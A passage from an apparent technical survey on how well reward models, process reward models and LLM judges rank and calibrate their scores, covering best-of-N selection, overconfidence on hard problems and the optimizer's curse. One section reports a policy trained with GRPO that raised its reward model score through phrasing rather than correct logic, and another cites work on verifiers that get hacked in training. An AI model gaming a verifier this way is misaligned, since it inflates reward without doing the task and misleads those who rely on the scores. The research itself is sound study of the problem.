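### Measuring ranking

The standard measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, abbreviated AUC or AUROC. The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers a verifier accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, as the threshold for acceptance moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting one half:

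$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-}),$$

where $s^{+}$ is the score of the correct answer and $s^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

In the example, 480 correct answers and 120 wrong ones score 0.9, and 120 correct and 280 wrong ones score 0.3. There are 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in 134,400 of them and ties in 91,200. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (134,400 + 45,600) / 240,000 = 0.75.

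Selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two outputs whose true rewards differ, again counting ties as one half. If outputs are only right or wrong, it equals 1 − AUC over the same pairs, or 0.25 in the example. It also works for graded rewards, and Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) use it that way in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They built a task in which a model explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, and a program computes exactly how good the explanation is. They also scored the same explanations with deliberately weakened verifiers.

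One of these verifiers could not distinguish certain related features of a request. Another rewarded an explanation for citing the true reasons but did not penalise it for also citing irrelevant ones. Their average distances from the true reward were similar, at 0.076 and 0.090, but the second verifier's selection error was much higher, at 0.132 compared with 0.048. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. Arunkumar and colleagues then used selection error to predict which verifiers would do damage in training.

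These measures depend heavily on which pairs of answers they include. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A confidence measure gives every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard question 0.05. It is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help choose among answers to the same question, because they all have the same score. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its AUC over all answers is 0.95, so a high pooled AUC does not guarantee useful selection either.

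Taubenfeld and colleagues instead propose within-question discrimination, which measures how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question. They tested it with nine models on four datasets, using the models' confidence in each answer to weight a majority vote.

| How the model rates its answer | ECE after rescaling | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved by weighted voting |
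|---|---|---|---|
| States 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| States a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of its own text | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability it assigns to "1" when asked if it is right | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The savings in samples are relative to a plain majority vote that reaches the same accuracy as ten weighted samples. The best-calibrated of the four methods saved the least, whereas ranking the methods by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by savings. Four methods is a small sample, but the thought experiment gives a good reason to expect this result.

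The same distinction appears outside mathematics. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested whether agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings can judge their own progress. All eight models' confidence ranked judgements better than chance when judgements from different tasks were pooled, but within a single run, one model's confidence was close to useless.

### Whether choosing an answer needs calibration

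There is a simple argument that calibration is irrelevant to best-of-N. It has three premises:

1. Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score, so scores affect the result only through comparisons between answers to the same question.
2. A strictly increasing transformation, such as squaring scores between 0 and 1, leaves every comparison as it was.
3. Such a transformation can make a calibrated verifier badly calibrated, or the reverse.

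Two verifiers can therefore differ widely in calibration and still pick the same answer every time. Park and colleagues make this argument in a paper on calibrating PRMs and extend it to beam search.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the mathematical version. They prove that for a fixed question, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on the policy's accuracy $\pi$ and the verifier's ROC curve, which no increasing transformation can change. With two samples the formula is short:

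$$\text{accuracy} = \pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}.$$

Both samples are right with probability $\pi^2$, and exactly one is right with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$. When exactly one is right, the verifier picks it with probability equal to the AUC. If the 1,000 answers in the example all belonged to one question, accuracy would rise from 0.60 to 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.72.

With many samples, the AUC is no longer enough to predict accuracy. Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy then depends on the start of the ROC curve, where only the highest-scoring answers pass. The example verifier's accuracy levels off at 80%, because 80% of the answers it scores 0.9 are correct. A second verifier might give a high score to half the correct answers and a low score to everything else. Its AUC would also be 0.75 and its accuracy with two samples would also be 72%, but with more samples its accuracy would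 approach 100%.

The argument from ranking applies only to errors that a single increasing transformation could undo for all the answers to a question. Suppose a verifier adds 0.3 to the scores of long solutions and nothing to short ones. A long wrong solution that should score 0.5 then gets 0.8 and ranks above a short correct one scored 0.7, so the overconfidence also causes a ranking error. A positive signed gap cannot distinguish this case from a uniform shift, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

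The first premise also fails for some common ways of selecting an answer. The voting rule of Uesato and colleagues adds up the scores of samples with the same final answer, so two samples that answer 5 with scores of 0.5 each beat one that answers 6 with a score of 0.9. Squaring keeps the individual scores in the same order but changes the totals to 0.50 and 0.81, so 6 wins. When step scores are combined, ranking solutions by their lowest step score gives the same order after any increasing transformation of the step scores. Ranking them by the product of their step scores gives the same order after squaring, but not after most other increasing transformations.

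Training with GRPO depends on more than the ranking of the scores but less than their exact values. Multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding a constant to every score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, but squaring the scores changes the advantages when the scores are graded rather than binary. In Arunkumar and colleagues' training runs, errors that preserved the ranking did no harm.

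### Decisions that need a probability

Other decisions compare a score with a fixed number, or put it into a formula, and for these the value itself matters.

The clearest case is setting a sampling budget. To have at least one correct answer with probability $C$ when each sample succeeds with probability $p$, Park and colleagues need

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples, rounded up. For a target of 99%, a question with $p = 0.9$ needs two samples and one with $p = 0.5$ needs seven. If a PRM gives 0.9 to a question whose true value is 0.5, the system draws two samples and has a 75% chance of at least one correct answer, not 99%. Even that assumes a perfect verifier to pick it out.

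Abstaining works similarly. One of the prompts Ghosh and colleagues used offers a model 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is correct, answering is better than passing when $p - 2(1-p) > 0$, which means $p$ above two thirds. Taken as a probability, a score of 0.9 implies an average of 0.7 points per answer. The 600 answers scored 0.9 in the example would average only 0.4. Answering all of them would still be better than passing on all of them, but a system that could tell easy from hard would pass on every hard one, because the hard ones average −0.5 points and the easy ones 0.85.

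A rule for stopping needs to know when the current best answer is good enough, and for that a single probability may be too little. The PRM in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* outputs two numbers for each prefix: a mean success probability $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which expresses how sure the estimate is. Together they define a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over probabilities, with standard deviation

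$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa + 1}} .$$

A score of 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.10 if $\kappa$ is 8 and 0.05 if $\kappa$ is 35. Sampling stops when the low estimate for the best solution exceeds the high estimate for every other solution. This rule compares solutions with each other, but it depends on the size of the differences between their scores, so squaring the scores could make sampling stop too early or too late.

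Alarms depend most directly on the score's numerical value. A monitor that interrupts an agent when its estimated chance of success falls below 0.2 will not interrupt if an overconfident PRM gives 0.5 to a prefix from which the agent succeeds one time in ten.

A well-chosen threshold can replace calibrated scores here, but only while the mix of questions stays the same. A developer could check a few hundred answers, find that those scored above 0.97 are right 90% of the time, and use 0.97 as the cutoff. This amounts to calibrating the verifier at a single point. In the example with easy and hard answers, the success rate at a score of 0.9 is 80% with two easy answers to every hard one, but would be 65% if the proportions were reversed.

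Choosing an answer and deciding how many to sample require different properties of a score, so a system can use a different score for each. In their adaptive version of best-of-N, Ma and colleagues use calibrated estimates to set the number of samples and the original, uncalibrated PRM to pick the winner. Park and colleagues do the same.

### How few rollouts limit the measurement

Noise in rollout estimates affects tests of a PRM as well as its training labels. Park and colleagues ran eight rollouts from each prefix, so the standard error of each estimate can be as high as 0.18. Even a perfect PRM would therefore seem to make large errors on many individual prefixes.

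The Brier score against rollout estimates has a floor because squared errors do not average out. Even a perfect PRM has an expected Brier score equal to the average over the prefixes of $p(1-p)/N$, the variance of a rollout estimate. This is at most 0.031 with eight rollouts and 0.25 with one, so Brier scores based on different numbers of rollouts are not comparable. Park and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.07 to 0.13 for their recalibrated PRM on MATH problems, so noise accounts for less than half of even the lowest. The positive Brier score also has a floor, because noise alone makes some of the PRM's scores look too high.

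ECE is less affected by rollout noise because it averages over the prefixes in a bin before taking the distance. Even a perfectly calibrated PRM would still show some ECE, and the amount depends on the total number of rollouts in each bin. With 200 prefixes spread evenly over ten bins and eight rollouts each, it would be up to about 0.03. With 20,000 prefixes, it falls to about 0.003. The true uncertainty is larger because a PRM tends to overrate or underrate all the prefixes of a problem together, so thousands of prefixes from the 60 AIME problems in Park and colleagues' test can't be treated as independent observations.

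The signed gap has no such floor. Errors in rollout estimates cancel on average, so using few rollouts makes the gap less precise but does not bias it. A shortage of rollouts therefore does not explain why a PRM's mean score is far above the mean success rate over many problems.

Prefixes that almost never succeed cause the most trouble, and Ma and colleagues name them as a weak point of their method. If the true success probability is 0.02, all eight rollouts fail 85% of the time, and if it is 0.1, they all fail 43% of the time. When all eight fail, the estimate is zero in both cases. But a 99% chance of at least one correct answer takes 228 samples at a probability of 0.02 and 44 at 0.1, and no number of samples is enough if the true probability is zero.

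## How overconfident verifiers are, and why

PRMs and model judges usually overstate the chance that an answer is right, especially on problems the policy rarely solves. The size of the error varies widely, and a few verifiers understate the chance instead.

### PRM scores against rollout success

Park and colleagues had six policies each write eight solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They ran eight rollouts from every prefix of every solution and compared each prefix's success rate with its score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best small open PRM on a benchmark of the time. The two R1 policies in the table are small models that imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

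| Policy | MATH, solved in one try | MATH, ECE | AIME, solved in one try | AIME, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 9.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 7.8% | 0.48 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 |

By the positive Brier score, overestimates account for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH, depending on the policy, and at least 96% on AIME.

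The error is largest for the weakest policy on MATH but for the strongest policy on AIME. Nearly all the AIME errors are overestimates, so adding the ECE to the success rate roughly gives the PRM's mean score, which is about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B. The PRM correctly scored the stronger policy's work higher, but the mean scores differ by about 0.41 while the success rates differ by only 0.14.

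ACE reverses the order on AIME, with 0.49 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.37 for R1-Qwen-7B. This reversal is weak evidence about the PRM. If a policy almost never succeeds, the error in each bin is close to the bin's mean score, so equally weighted bins between 0 and 1 average about 0.5 regardless of the PRM.

The most extreme scores went to questions with no solution steps. Park and colleagues put these scores into the formula for sampling budgets. With their target of 99%, the formula gives a budget of one sample only if the score is at least 0.99. The budgets averaged 1.04 samples per MATH question and 1.25 per AIME question, so at least 96% of the MATH questions and 75% of the AIME questions must have scored 0.99 or more, though the best of the six policies solves 14% of the AIME problems. Some of this gap comes from the difference between valid steps and eventual success, since a bare question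 contains no wrong steps.

Another PRM in the same tests, ReasonEval-7B, was fairly well calibrated from the start but bad at choosing answers. Using it to pick the best of 64 solutions lowered R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH from 76% to 63%, while using the overconfident Qwen PRM raised accuracy to 86%.

### Error rates of model judges

Many judges only accept or reject an answer. Counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, we can still compute a signed gap. If the policy is right with probability $p$, the gap is

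$$\text{signed gap} = (1-p)\,\rho^+ - p\,\rho^- ,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers it rejects. The gap is zero at $p = \rho^+/(\rho^+ + \rho^-)$. Below that success rate the judge is overconfident on average, and above it underconfident.

The error rates in the next table come from the survey by Gupta and Joshi, and the last column follows from the formula. Cai and colleagues measured the first pair with a language model as verifier. The two rubric rows give the error rates of a weak judge, with the verdicts of a panel of frontier models as ground truth. The last row is for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) used in *Noise-corrected GRPO* to test a correction for noisy rewards.

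| Verifier and test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Overconfident if the success rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 67% |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 60% |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 82% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 5% |

The first verifier would have a signed gap of +0.19 on a policy that is right 30% of the time and −0.06 on one that is right 80% of the time. The same verifier can thus be overconfident for one policy and underconfident for another even if its error rates stay the same, though in practice they change too.

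AceMath-7B-RM is a counterexample to the claim that learned verifiers always accept too much. For a policy that is right 30% of the time, its signed gap would be −0.10. But the wrong answers in this test were synthetic corruptions of solutions, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. The two rates also depend on the cutoff that turns the model's score into a verdict. A lower cutoff would reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones. The 2.0% is therefore weak evidence about how many mistakes the model would accept from a strong policy.

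The rubric figures have a different weakness in that they omit mistakes the weak judge shares with the frontier panel. These mistakes seem to be common, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

### Stated confidence

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses, each with one correct and one subtly wrong. Each model chose the better response and stated its confidence in that choice.

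| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The last column, accuracy plus ECE, is the highest mean confidence a judge can have stated, because the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE. It equals the actual mean if the judge was overconfident at every confidence level. For 13 of the 14 judges the sum lies between 0.82 and 0.95, while accuracy runs from 0.20 to 0.77. The judges seem to have stated a confidence of about 0.9 largely regardless of how often they were right. If so, the accurate judges were better calibrated mostly because they were right more often, and their better calibration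 is not evidence that they were better at recognising their own mistakes.

Some of these figures probably exaggerate the problem. Choosing at random between two responses would give an accuracy of 0.50, and several judges did much worse. The likely reason is that JudgeBench normally presents each pair in both orders and counts a judge as wrong if its choice changes with the order. The judge's stated confidence then refers to a single verdict, while its accuracy is measured by a stricter test that depends on both.

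In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested the same judges on JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for judging had an ECE of 0.26 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench. They attribute the lower figure to the judges' high accuracy on RewardBench. A model that is nearly always confident looks well calibrated on questions it nearly always gets right, so a low ECE on an easy benchmark is poor evidence that its confidence will fall on harder questions.

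They also tried voting, in which the judge gives ten verdicts on the same pair and its confidence is the share that agree with the majority. On JudgeBench, this left Llama judges overconfident but made Qwen judges underconfident. For the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model, voting gave an ECE of 0.22, worse than the 0.15 from asking the judge for a number. Ten samples from one model can repeat the same mistake, so their agreement measures consistency and may have little to do with correctness.

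### Token probabilities

Another possible measure of confidence is the probability a language-model judge assigns to the word that states its verdict. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) tested this measure in *VERDI* on tasks where a judge decides whether a text supports a claim. When GPT-4.1-mini returned its analysis and verdict in a fixed data format, between 99.4% and 100% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. If those probabilities were calibrated, fewer than one in a thousand of these verdicts would be wrong. But on FEVER, where the judge compared 500 claims with Wikipedia passages, 95% of the wrong verdicts also had a probability above 0.999.

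The small remaining differences were of little use for ranking. The AUC was 0.52 on FEVER, 0.51 on a set of biomedical claims and 0.37 on news summaries. For three Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.49. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model tended to assign a higher probability to wrong verdicts than to right ones.

The probabilities plausibly saturate because they depend on everything the judge has already written. After an analysis that concludes a claim is unsupported, "no" is almost certain to be the next word, however bad the analysis was. Token probabilities did work in some settings. GPT-4.1-mini's verdict probabilities had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.995 on seven criteria from Indeed for checking texts about job applications.

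The newest judges in these studies are GPT-5.4-mini and the Qwen3.5 models, so none of the figures cover a frontier model of late 2026. Outsiders also can't repeat all of the tests on newer models, because some tests require token probabilities. According to Qi and colleagues, as of March 2026 Anthropic did not release these for any Claude model, and OpenAI withheld them for its reasoning models whenever reasoning was switched on. Outsiders can still measure stated confidence and error rates without them.

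### Harder problems

The Qwen PRM's ECE on R1-Qwen-7B's outputs rose from 0.11 on MATH to 0.51 on AIME. R1-Qwen-7B's success rate fell by 0.61 between the two benchmarks, while the PRM's mean score fell by at most about 0.2. AIME problems are both harder than the PRM's training problems and different in kind, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating difficulty. They used 15 models as both policies and judges, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions of knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each policy answered every problem 64 times. The judges then saw eight of these answers per problem and policy, four right and four wrong where possible. Without an answer key, they had to reason about each answer before accepting or rejecting it. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty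 by how often the 15 models solved it.

As problems got harder, judges accepted fewer correct answers, but their rate of catching wrong answers showed no consistent trend. The judges' written reasoning suggests why. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, which fails if their own solution is wrong. In one problem, two people each have a bag with five balls of different colours. One moves a random ball to the other's bag, and the other then moves a random ball back. The policy correctly gave the probability that the bags end up the same as 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false negatives contained a mistake of this kind.

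By itself, that effect lowers the mean verdict and so reduces overconfidence, but a higher share of wrong answers increases it. For example, the language-model verifier with a false positive rate of 33.6% would wrongly accept 17% of all answers if half were wrong, and 30% if 90% were wrong. A judge can therefore become more overconfident on harder problems without getting worse at spotting errors.

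Judges that reason at length may have both weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models in thinking mode, and these caught fewer wrong answers and rejected more right ones on hard problems.

### The missing policy

One cause of overconfidence, according to Park and colleagues, is that a PRM's score does not account for which policy will continue the solution, so a score that suits a strong policy is too high for a weak one. The results on MATH fit this explanation well, since the ECE is highest for the weakest policy and lowest for the strongest.

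The lack of information about the policy in the PRM's input accounts for some of the differences between policies on MATH, but not for why the scores are too high for all six policies. A PRM without this information whose scores were right on average over the six would overrate the weak policies and underrate the strong ones, but the Qwen PRM overrated them all. Its scores might suit some stronger policy that was not tested. For the six that were, naming the policy would help only if the PRM had also learned how often each one succeeds. On AIME, the error even grows with the policy's strength, which is the opposite of what the missing input would cause.

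### Mistakes that read well

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in judges, and it is the clearest evidence on why stronger policies can be harder to score. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, the stronger model. Nearly all judges accepted a larger share of wrong answers from stronger models, and this happened in all three subjects. The pattern also held with two other prompts, with the two thinking models, and with Qwen3-235B as the judge.

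Zhou and colleagues compared policies only on problems that every policy had answered wrongly at least once, and took one wrong answer per problem from each policy, so the strong models' mistakes did not simply come from harder problems.

Their explanation is that weak models make mistakes that can be detected in the written solution. Asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes from the first six have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and answered 1. The judge detected the contradiction. A stronger model is more likely to miss a case early on and reason consistently from there, so its solution has no contradiction to detect. To test this more widely, they had GPT-4.1-mini search wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. The stronger the policy, the fewer of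 its wrong answers had such flaws.

This is good evidence, though it is a correlation, and GPT-4.1-mini could itself miss subtle flaws. Nobody in the study removed the visible flaws from a weak model's answers to see whether judges would then accept them. Three other things could contribute to the decline:

- **Shared mistakes.** A judge that solves the problem itself will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which judges did better on answers from a different model family. In the comparison between 0.68 and 0.17, the judge and the stronger policy are both Qwen models, so the drop may be partly a family effect.
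- **Rare failures.** A strong model's wrong answers on a problem it usually solves may be an unusual selection, and most of its good reasoning may survive in them.
- **Errors in the ground truth.** Some answers that count as wrong may be right. These would make up a larger share of the "wrong" answers of a model that seldom fails. Zhou and colleagues used several answer checkers and two language models to limit this.

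None of these seems likely to explain the whole trend, because it holds for so many judges and subjects.

A lower rate of catching errors also does not necessarily mean a larger signed gap. Suppose the weaker policy is wrong 50% of the time and the stronger one 15% of the time. At the measured rates, accepted errors would make up 16% of all answers from the weaker policy and 12% from the stronger one. A user of the stronger policy would see slightly fewer accepted errors, even though the judge would catch a much smaller share of that policy's errors.

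The AIME results for PRMs fit the same account. R1-Qwen-7B's solutions got much higher scores than Llama-3.2-1B's, although both models usually failed, as one would expect if the PRM responds partly to how competent a solution looks. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and the R1 models' long solutions may also differ from the PRM's training data in other ways.

### Biased labels and writing style

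PRMs trained on hard labels have a further reason to be overconfident, because one lucky rollout is enough to make a label positive. But this bias can't be the main cause of the Qwen PRM's high scores. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* was trained on labels with exactly this bias, and the same budget formula allocated an average of 5.5 samples per MATH question with its scores, against 1.04 with the Qwen PRM's. Its scores were therefore less extreme despite its more biased labels, at least on bare questions. The two PRMs also differ in training data, model and what their labels mean, so the comparison shows only that other causes can outweigh the label bias.

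The evidence on style comes from an experiment, cited by Gupta and Joshi, in which researchers used GRPO to train a policy to score higher on a PRM. When they rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. Rephrasing should leave the logic intact, so a good part of the gain must have come from wording. The experiment doesn't show how much wording inflates the scores of ordinary answers, because training had pushed this policy towards whatever phrasing the PRM scored highly.

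Consistency can also mislead when the text is the judge's own. Qi and colleagues measured how many steps of GPT-4.1-mini's analysis agreed with its final verdict. Low agreement was a useful warning sign, but in 59% of the model's wrong verdicts on FEVER, at least four fifths of the steps agreed with the verdict. These errors usually came from misread evidence or borderline claims, neither of which leaves a contradiction in the analysis.

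## Why choosing the highest-scoring answer hides failures

Most of the overconfidence figures so far describe all the answers a verifier scored. Users of best-of-N see only the highest-scoring answers, whose scores tend to be more inflated than the rest, even when the verifier is right on average.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if the errors average zero for each option, an option can come first because it is good or because the analysts overestimated it. Picking the highest estimate therefore favours overestimated options, so the winning estimate is too high on average.

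Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $s$ be an option's estimate and $v$ its true value, and call the chosen option $a$ and the truly best option $b$. Then

$$s_a - v_a \;\ge\; s_a - v_b \;\ge\; s_b - v_b .$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $a$. The right-hand side averages zero, so the overestimate on the left averages zero or more.

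With three equally good options and independent, bell-shaped errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce the effect. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is too high by an average of 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original simulation. Shared errors also reduce the effect, because a mistake that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which option wins.

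Accepting only scores above a cutoff inflates them, much as choosing the highest score does. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that modifies itself and keeps a change only if the measured gain is positive. Suppose a change does harm of size $e$ and the measurement error has a standard deviation of $e$. The change passes 16% of the time. When it passes, the measurement is too high by $1.53e$ on average, so the change looks like a gain of about half $e$.

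### When calibration prevents it

A verifier escapes the curse if each score is calibrated given everything known about the group, including the scores of the other candidates:

$$\Pr(y_i = 1 \mid s_1, \ldots, s_N) = s_i \quad \text{for every candidate } i.$$

The scores already determine which candidate wins, so learning that candidate $i$ won adds no information, and its chance of being right is still $s_i$.

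Ordinary calibration is weaker because it uses only the candidate's own score. The two conditions would be equivalent if the candidates were independent, as with answers to N unrelated problems. But candidates in best-of-N answer the same problem, so the other scores are evidence of how hard it is. One high score among fifteen low ones suggests a hard problem, where a high score is more likely to be a mistake.

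Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are hard, and the policy is right 90% of the time on easy problems and 10% of the time on hard ones. On both kinds, the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 accepted answers, 82 are for easy problems, with 81 right, and 18 are for hard problems, with 9 right. So 90% of accepted answers are right, and the same arithmetic gives 10% for rejected ones. A verifier that scores accepted answers 0.9 and rejected answers 0.1 is therefore perfectly calibrated over all answers. The table shows the results when best-of-N uses these scores and breaks ties at random.

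| Samples per problem | Mean score of the chosen answer | Chosen answers that are right | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 63% | +0.09 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 73% | +0.15 |
| Very many | 0.90 | 74% | +0.16 |

Accepted answers come mostly from easy problems, but best-of-N returns one answer per problem. With many samples, half of the returned answers come from hard problems, where only half of the accepted answers are right. Selection raises accuracy by 24 points here, but the gain estimated from the scores is 40 points. Scoring the returned answers again with the same verifier would not reveal this gap, because the system chose them for their high scores. A rule that stops sampling at the first score of 0.9 would also return wrong answers to hard problems.

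Using the other candidates' scores would correct the error in this example. If the verifier accepts only one of sixteen answers, the problem is almost certainly hard, and the accepted answer should get a score of 0.5.

### A ceiling that sampling cannot raise

On the hard problems, accuracy stops at 50% because every batch of new samples adds right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion. Let $\pi$ be the policy's chance of being right, $T$ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

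$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)} .$$

If $\pi$ is 10%, a thousand samples contain 100 right answers and 900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 90 of each, so half of the accepted answers are wrong. Drawing more samples does not change this proportion. If $\pi$ is 2%, the verifier accepts 18 of the 20 right answers and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so about 84% of accepted answers are wrong.

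| Policy is right | Wrong among accepted, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 | With T raised to 1 | With F cut to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 47% | 9% |
| 2% | 84% | 83% | 35% |

Cutting a verifier's false positives to a tenth helps far more than having it accept every correct answer, which makes almost no difference. A verifier for repeated sampling can therefore reject many correct answers without much loss.

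The ceiling is easy to miss in coverage charts, which count a problem as solved if any sample is right. At a success rate of 2%, enough samples bring coverage close to 100%, but a system that returns an accepted answer is right only 16% of the time.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much false verdicts reduce accuracy. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, and the experimenters flipped some of a checker's verdicts at random. Best-of-32 was right on 77.2% of questions with no verdicts flipped, 53.1% with 10% flipped, and 28.7% with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, it was right on 21.1%, no better than picking an answer at random. If every question had the average success rate, the formula would predict 71% with 10% flipped. The real figure is lower, presumably because success rates vary and questions that the model rarely solves drag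 the average down.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a limit to how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy in programming. They used the unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, as the verifier, and a much larger hidden test suite as ground truth. Among programs that passed the unit tests, those written by weaker models failed the larger suite more often. For several models, even the passing programs were correct less often than a single unselected attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling would let those models match it.

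When each wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the calculation treated computation as free. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. For some weak models, the best number of attempts was zero once the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the value of a right one.

This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges catch the mistakes of weak models more easily. They measured the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The second share also depends on how often the model being judged is right, so it can be higher for a weak model even when its mistakes are easier to catch.

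Drawing more samples does not remove flawed reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic checks of mathematical solutions with manual ones and found a gap in accuracy at every sample count tested.

### The start of the ROC curve

Most learned verifiers give graded scores, so a user can reduce false positives by raising the cutoff, which lowers both $F$ and $T$ towards the start of the ROC curve. Best-of-N with many samples behaves like a very strict cutoff, because the selected answer nearly always scores near the top of the verifier's range.

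Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy on a question therefore approaches a limit set by the slope of the curve at its start. If $r$ is that slope, where the false positive rate is close to zero, the limit is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + (1-\pi)} .$$

The slope is how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to get a top score. Multiplying the policy's odds of being right by the slope gives the odds that a top-scoring answer is right. A policy that is right 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, so reaching 90% accuracy, or odds of 9 to 1, takes a slope of 81. A policy that is right 2% of the time needs a slope of 441. The limit is 100% only if the slope is infinite, for example because some right answers outscore every wrong one.

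Tests with few samples reveal little about this part of the curve. Three samples have only a 3% chance of including one from the top 1% of the verifier's scores, while 200 samples have an 87% chance. Dorner and colleagues consider any verifier whose best-of-N accuracy stays below 100% in the limit. They prove that, up to any fixed number of samples, another verifier can match its accuracy as closely as one likes, yet approach 100% with more samples. A third verifier can match it just as closely over the same range, yet fall to zero with more samples.

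Accuracy can fall to zero with more samples only if the ROC curve isn't concave, meaning that some range of high scores is less reliable than a lower range. If the curve is concave, more samples never reduce accuracy, but small tests still don't provide a useful upper limit on it.

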